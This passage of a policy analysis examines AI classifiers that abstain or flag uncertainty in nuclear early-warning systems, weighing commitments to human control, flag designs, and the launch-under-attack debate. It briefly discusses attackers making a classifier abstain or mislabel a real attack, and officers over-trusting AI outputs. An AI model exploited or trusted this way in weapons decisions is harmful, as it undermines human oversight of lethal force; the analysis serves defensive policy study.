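A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have committed themselves to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. They made the appeal at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). At a forum before the conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could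 shorten decisions and leave less time for deliberation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

The newest understanding between nuclear powers is also the vaguest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Read literally, this means that the AI makes the decision and a human takes part. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans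 in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### Would a late deferral comply?

Suppose the classifier abstains, the officers can't resolve the case, and the warning reaches the president one minute before a launch order would come too late. If the president orders a launch, a human has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden–Xi statement requires. If the president runs out of time and the missiles stay in their silos, nobody has decided to use nuclear weapons, which is also compatible with the statement. Only an automatic launch when time runs out would clearly violate it.

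Deferral would also satisfy Section 1638, provided that people still carried out the order. It would satisfy the Trump–Xi understanding too, since a classifier that abstains has made no decision for a human to be involved in. The Pentagon's 2024 employment strategy covers an earlier stage, requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, but an officer who could only forward the flag would still be in the loop.

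Resolution 80/23 and the Senate draft are harder to satisfy. A president who learns of the classifier's uncertainty with a minute left is not overseeing the classifier in any ordinary sense, though officers who watched it throughout the event might be. An operator who sees only a flag, without the raw data, has arguably not received "adequate" monitoring data. But the nuclear powers didn't vote for the resolution, and the Senate draft refers to responsibility for the use of force, which may not extend to a program that only assesses warnings.

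None of the phrases quoted here sets a minimum time or specifies what the human must be able to see. A commitment that ruled out late deferrals would need to do both, for example by requiring that an officer have the raw data and at least five minutes before the deadline. Commands could test that requirement in a timed exercise. They would find that no deferral at the confidence assessment could meet it for a submarine-launched missile, which in Marsh's timeline leaves the president between zero and two and a half minutes.

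## Could the flag or the alert posture be arranged so that abstention favours restraint?

In peacetime, a command could probably make abstention favour restraint by changing when the flag appears, what information comes with it and how officers must treat it. Those arrangements would be harder to maintain in a crisis if the president might have to decide within minutes, so the launch posture matters at least as much as the flag's design. Nobody appears to have tested these arrangements in a warning centre, and the case for them rests mostly on existing procedures and calculation.

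### An early flag that expires

An abstention during sensor processing adds almost no delay in an ICBM attack, because the officers are waiting for the radar anyway. A designer could therefore let the classifier abstain only at this stage and have the system request another reading automatically.

The flag would expire at a set time, such as when a radar should have found the object. Officers would then treat the warning as an ordinary detection by one kind of sensor, which supports only low confidence. The president wouldn't have to interpret a flag about older data after better data had replaced it.

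Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a related proposal by three Chinese experts to reduce false alarms by combining several scans within a "prediction gate". Such a gate is normally the area where a real object should appear next, given its path so far. Suppose that in each scan a real missile has a 90% chance of appearing in the gate and stray noise has a 10% chance. Requiring two detections in three scans would accept 97.2% of missiles and 2.8% of noise, so both kinds of error would be rarer than with a single scan. Requiring all three would cut the noise to 0.1% but miss 27% of the missiles. Nuño and Standley (2018), in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, describe the same problem in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions. If the software requires several sensors to agree, it reports fewer real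 events, a problem insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome".

These figures depend on the noise in one scan being independent of the noise in the next. Sunlight on cloud, which caused the Soviet alarm of 1983, could stay in view for several scans, so a reading from a second satellite that sees the same place from another angle would be a better check than another scan from the first. Under Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, satellite warning for a region already counts as fully capable only if two satellites cover all of it, according to Hayes. But infrared satellites can follow a missile only while its engines burn, so the second reading has to come quickly.

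The main objection is that a submarine-launched missile leaves little time for another reading. The system could set a shorter expiry time for launches close to the coast, but then more doubtful detections would reach the commander unresolved.

### A flag that gives its cause

Hayes writes that regional warning units must immediately report an outage if their capability changes, or is expected to change, for more than two minutes. They must also give the cause and say when they expect to be working again. An uncertainty flag could follow the same format. Instead of "uncertain", the screen might show that the object's brightness fits a missile but its path does not, that a second satellite will have a view in 40 seconds, and that the radar in Greenland should detect a real missile by minute seven. The officer would then know whom to call, and the lack of a radar track by minute seven would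 be evidence against an attack.

This format would also make it harder to mistake an abstention for a sensor outage. The clinicians who seemed to read a deferral as a sign of health were shown no reason for it. A stated reason might have prevented the mistake, but the experiment didn't test that.

The program may be unable to identify why it abstained, because a new type of missile, a failing sensor and an odd reflection could all produce the same result on a novelty test. A wrong explanation could be worse than none, because officers would spend their two minutes checking the wrong thing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists "model hallucinations" among the hazards of using AI in nuclear command systems, and a program that wrote free-text explanations would be exposed to them.

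The expected time of the next evidence is more dependable than the program's explanations. Engineers can calculate it from the positions of the satellites and radars and the path a real missile would take, and check the calculation against test launches. A designer who doubted the explanations could leave them out and still show when the next sensor should report.

### A flag that never counts towards an attack

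A command could also rule that an abstention never counts as a positive indication of attack, even in a crisis. Whenever the classifier abstained, the commander would assess the warning as if the classifier didn't exist. The rule would prevent officers from counting a flag as an outage under the crisis practice that Blair described.

An attacker could exploit the rule by making the classifier abstain until the deadline had passed. Nuño and Standley describe how an enemy might exploit officers' preference for harmless explanations, for example by passing off a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a meteorite. The enemy might also cause false alarms beforehand to make officers reluctant to report the real attack. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to hide real missiles from the warning system, whereas terrorists or a weaker state would be more likely to fake an attack.

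However, the rule would apply only to the flag. Officers would still consider the satellite data and any radar track, so an attacker who confused the classifier would have to deceive the officers as well. That protection depends on officers being able to read the raw data, because if they saw only the classifier's output, an attacker would need to confuse only the classifier.

The rule also discards evidence. In the earlier crisis example, a flag and a radar detection together raised the odds of attack to 10 to 1, enough to justify a launch. Without the flag, the odds are even, which is not enough. The rule therefore prevents a justified launch if the flag really is ten times more likely in an attack, but it prevents a launch at even odds if the flag is no more likely in an attack than otherwise. Engineers can't measure which is true, so someone who considers a false alarm much worse than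 a missed attack has reason to accept the rule.

It is less certain that commanders would follow the abstention rule. Regional site commanders may already relax the two-action release rule in a crisis, and officers who are used to relaxing one safeguard might relax another. Announcing the abstention rule would make it harder to abandon, but an attacker would also learn what to exploit.

### A program that only looks for false alarms

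In peacetime, officers mostly need help dismissing false warnings. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present it to decision-makers who fear an attack is coming. The algorithm would learn from earlier false alerts and system failures. In effect, it would be a classifier with one category, "false alarm", that abstained on everything else.

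Sankaran points out that people have done this job by instinct. During a NATO exercise in 1983, US general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising American readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Petrov also spoke of a gut feeling. An algorithm might give the next officer something better to rely on, although Sankaran reports no tests of one.

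*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts 1,152 past cases to learn from, all moderately serious false alarms in American early warning, nearly three a week. This is probably the same series as Marsh's 999 possible threats with another year added. But a program that always answered "false alarm" would have been right all 1,152 times, so a perfect record on these cases would not show how a system would treat an attack. Falcone and colleagues warn that frequent, correct "no attack" outputs would convince officers that a system was more accurate than it was.

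Over-trust could then lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Nuño and Standley recall the two radar operators who detected aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in December 1941. One checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact, but headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers. A program trained on harmless explanations might also classify a real attack as harmless, and an attacker who knew its training data could try to make an attack resemble one of those explanations.

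Another problem is that officers would notice when the program failed to find a false alarm. The table shows how that should change crisis odds of 1 to 20, assuming the program wrongly labels 5% of real attacks as false alarms.

| Share of false alarms the program recognises | Odds of attack if it reports a false alarm | Odds of attack if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 to 120 | 1 to 15 |
| 60% | 1 to 240 | 1 to 8 |
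| 95% | 1 to 380 | about even |

The better any such program is at recognising false alarms, the more strongly its abstentions suggest a real attack. If classifying an alarm as false lowers the probability of an attack, failing to do so must raise it. A command could adopt a rule that abstentions never count as evidence of an attack, but officers who had seen the program classify 95% of earlier alarms as false would find the rule hard to obey.

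### Rehearsing with the leader

Warning crews practise constantly, but the people they advise rarely do. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is a study for Congress on how to give the president more time to decide. It was produced by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. The researchers found that training usually reaches only staff who spend most of their time on nuclear weapons. They recommend a yearly exercise for the president's main advisers. If the president can't attend, a former elected official or a close confidant could stand in.

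A leader rehearsing an abstention would hear a flagged assessment, ask what would resolve it and see waiting listed among the options. Politicians seem willing to try such exercises. Weiner and Kütt spent four days on Capitol Hill with the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, in which participants decide how to respond to a warning. Members of both parties and more than 30 senior congressional staff took part, according to *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*, a notice from Kütt's institute, IFSH in Hamburg.

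The exercises would have to be less predictable than the ones Nuño and Standley describe. Planners script those exercises months ahead, and they tend to escalate from political tension to a higher alert and then to a nuclear exchange. Crews who saw flags mainly in such exercises would learn to expect an attack after a flag, even though they would learn from their daily work that flags are harmless. Some exercises should therefore end with a false alarm and some with an attack, though any mix with enough attacks to be useful will make attacks seem more common than they are.

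Chambers and colleagues mention two other drawbacks, both of which they consider manageable. An official who attended only one exercise might rely on it too heavily in a real crisis, and a leaked account of a poor performance could embarrass the government and weaken deterrence. Exercises can also cause false alarms, as in November 1979, when test data appeared on live displays. In regional warning, officers begin a practice voice report by saying "exercise" three times. Practice data for a classifier would need a similar mark that the software couldn't lose.

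### The case for waiting until impact

All five designs leave the launch deadline in place. The United States could largely remove it by deciding never to launch before warheads explode. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive, Odom suggested this in 1979. He wanted to cancel the launch-under-attack option because warning systems were "just not good enough" and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The government kept the option. Three former heads of Strategic Command have since argued for abandoning it.

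Montoya and Kemp give the most detailed version of this argument in *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks. The two MIT researchers simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each of four scenarios 10,000 times. They favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile worked and that no warhead's explosion disrupted another. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

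They then ask how many missiles the United States would need. They count 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, submarines and bombers as targets before an attack. Each silo is one aim point, each base is two, and each aim point gets two warheads, so these targets take 300 of the 400 warheads and leave 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the silos are empty and no longer worth hitting, so the 102 surviving missiles are enough to cover the other targets.

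One step in their calculation is too generous, because the total of 300 warheads includes 12 for bomber bases, which a Russian attack with ballistic missiles alone would not empty. The United States would then need 112 warheads and have 102, but its submarines could easily supply the other 10. If Russia held some missiles back, more American missiles would survive, but some Russian silos would still be worth hitting.

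Montoya and Kemp also argue that the United States would retaliate after a real attack anyway, so the option to launch on warning makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. It can't reduce the number of warheads that land on the United States. Their argument assumes that the president or a successor could still send an order after the attack.

### The case for keeping the option

The 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which Nuño and Standley quote, held that keeping some forces on alert "maximizes decision time and preserves the range of U.S. response options", and that an enemy then could have no confidence in a surprise first strike. Missiles that can launch quickly do let a president decide later than slower missiles would. But critics object that launching on warning leaves the president only minutes, and a president who had ruled out launching before impact would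 have more time.

Chambers and colleagues describe three situations in which a quick nuclear launch might help: to respond to an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them, and to use American missiles before an attack destroys them. There might be hours or days to act in the first situation, and sometimes in the second. Only the third is launch on warning, and they consider it the least likely but the most dangerous.

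Supporters of keeping the option to launch on warning think it deters Russia in two ways. Russia can't count on destroying the ICBMs on the ground, and it can't predict what a president with only minutes to decide might do with hundreds of nuclear weapons. The second argument relies on the same haste that makes a mistake more likely. President Reagan's nuclear directive took a similar position, that the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it would respond. This deterrent would be weaker if Russia believed that an uncertainty flag would hold back an American launch.

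The two sides agree that American forces would survive an attack well enough to retaliate. They disagree about whether Russia would be noticeably bolder if it knew the ICBMs would stay in their silos, and nobody can observe attacks that deterrence prevented.

They also disagree about the danger of a mistake. Chambers and colleagues call a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely, partly because officers recognised every past false alarm before it required a presidential decision. That record is reassuring but short. Six alarms reached a threat assessment conference between 1977 and 1983. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of ending in a launch, there would have been a 53% chance that none did.

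Chambers and colleagues also reject de-alerting, which means physically changing the missiles so that they take hours or days to prepare for launch. They expect a re-alerting race in a crisis, which would give Russia a reason to strike before the United States finished. This objection doesn't apply to a president who leaves the missiles on alert but decides not to launch them before incoming warheads hit. Their argument against that policy is that a public promise would weaken deterrence and an adversary might discover a secret one.

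Their study drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they describe many of its conclusions as subjective. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate changed the subject to increasing decision time. Keeping the option of launch under attack therefore looks more like a premise of the study than a finding.

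The option is unlikely to disappear soon. Fetter (2026), in *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, reports that the estimated cost of Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missiles, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025. Fetter would have preferred to extend the life of the Minuteman, which would also have kept missiles in silos. The official in charge of the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy wants less emphasis on destroying enemy weapons to limit damage, according to Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). That would weaken the second of the three reasons for a quick launch but not the third.

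### Gaining time

Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection of launches would add only seconds or minutes, so they suggest giving priority to reducing false alarms. For a classifier, this means accuracy usually matters more than speed.

They see more potential in spotting an enemy's preparations before a launch. A warning at that stage would start planning and discussion, so they think a false one would do limited harm. A classifier that abstained then would leave time to find better evidence. They also recommend a handbook that sets out in advance what information a president would need in each kind of crisis, and a display of the situation so that the president doesn't have to follow it by conference call. An abstention flag would fit well on that display, along with the reason for abstaining and the expected time of the next evidence.

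Their other options would reduce the need to hurry. The United States could send more submarines to sea in a crisis, make its bombers harder to destroy, or build mobile ICBMs, although these would be expensive and politically unpopular. More robust communications would matter most to a president who feared losing contact with the forces. All of these would reduce the loss from a missed attack, M in the earlier formulas, and so make it safer to treat an unresolved warning as no attack.

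Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed a compromise called "decide under attack", which Falcone and colleagues support. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would stand even if the president died, so the president would have less reason to launch at once. Officers could keep working to resolve a flag after the president gave the order.

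The safety of this plan depends on what triggers the strike. If the forces wait for evidence of an explosion, an unresolved warning still ends without a launch. If they fire at a set time unless someone cancels, every unresolved abstention becomes more dangerous than it is now. Falcone and colleagues describe waiting for better evidence, such as confirmed impacts, but also rely on the president's power to cancel the strike. They acknowledge that an enemy might make several systems show a convincing but false attack, then cut communications before the president could cancel.

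### Which problems would remain?

If the United States ruled out launching before impact, a late answer from the fallback would still be useful, and a flag would no longer use up the time the president has to decide whether to launch. If officers still couldn't tell whether a warning was real by the expected time of impact, they would find out from whether missiles landed. An attacker could still destroy silos while officers investigated a flag, but couldn't prevent retaliation just by keeping them unsure.

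Officers could still misread an abstention or trust the classifier too much, and engineers would still have no data from a real attack. Commanders would still have to decide within minutes whether to get bombers into the air or move the president to safety. Determining whether a nuclear explosion had occurred could also require a classifier. Nuño and Standley describe the chance of a false alarm from the explosion sensors as extremely low but not zero. Officers would have more time to check such a report because retaliation would no longer depend on saving the silos.

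An American decision to wait would not bind Russia or China. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) described China as moving towards launch on warning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state towards launch on warning. If American bombers took off because a classifier had abstained, leaders in Moscow or Beijing might have only minutes to decide what the take-off meant.
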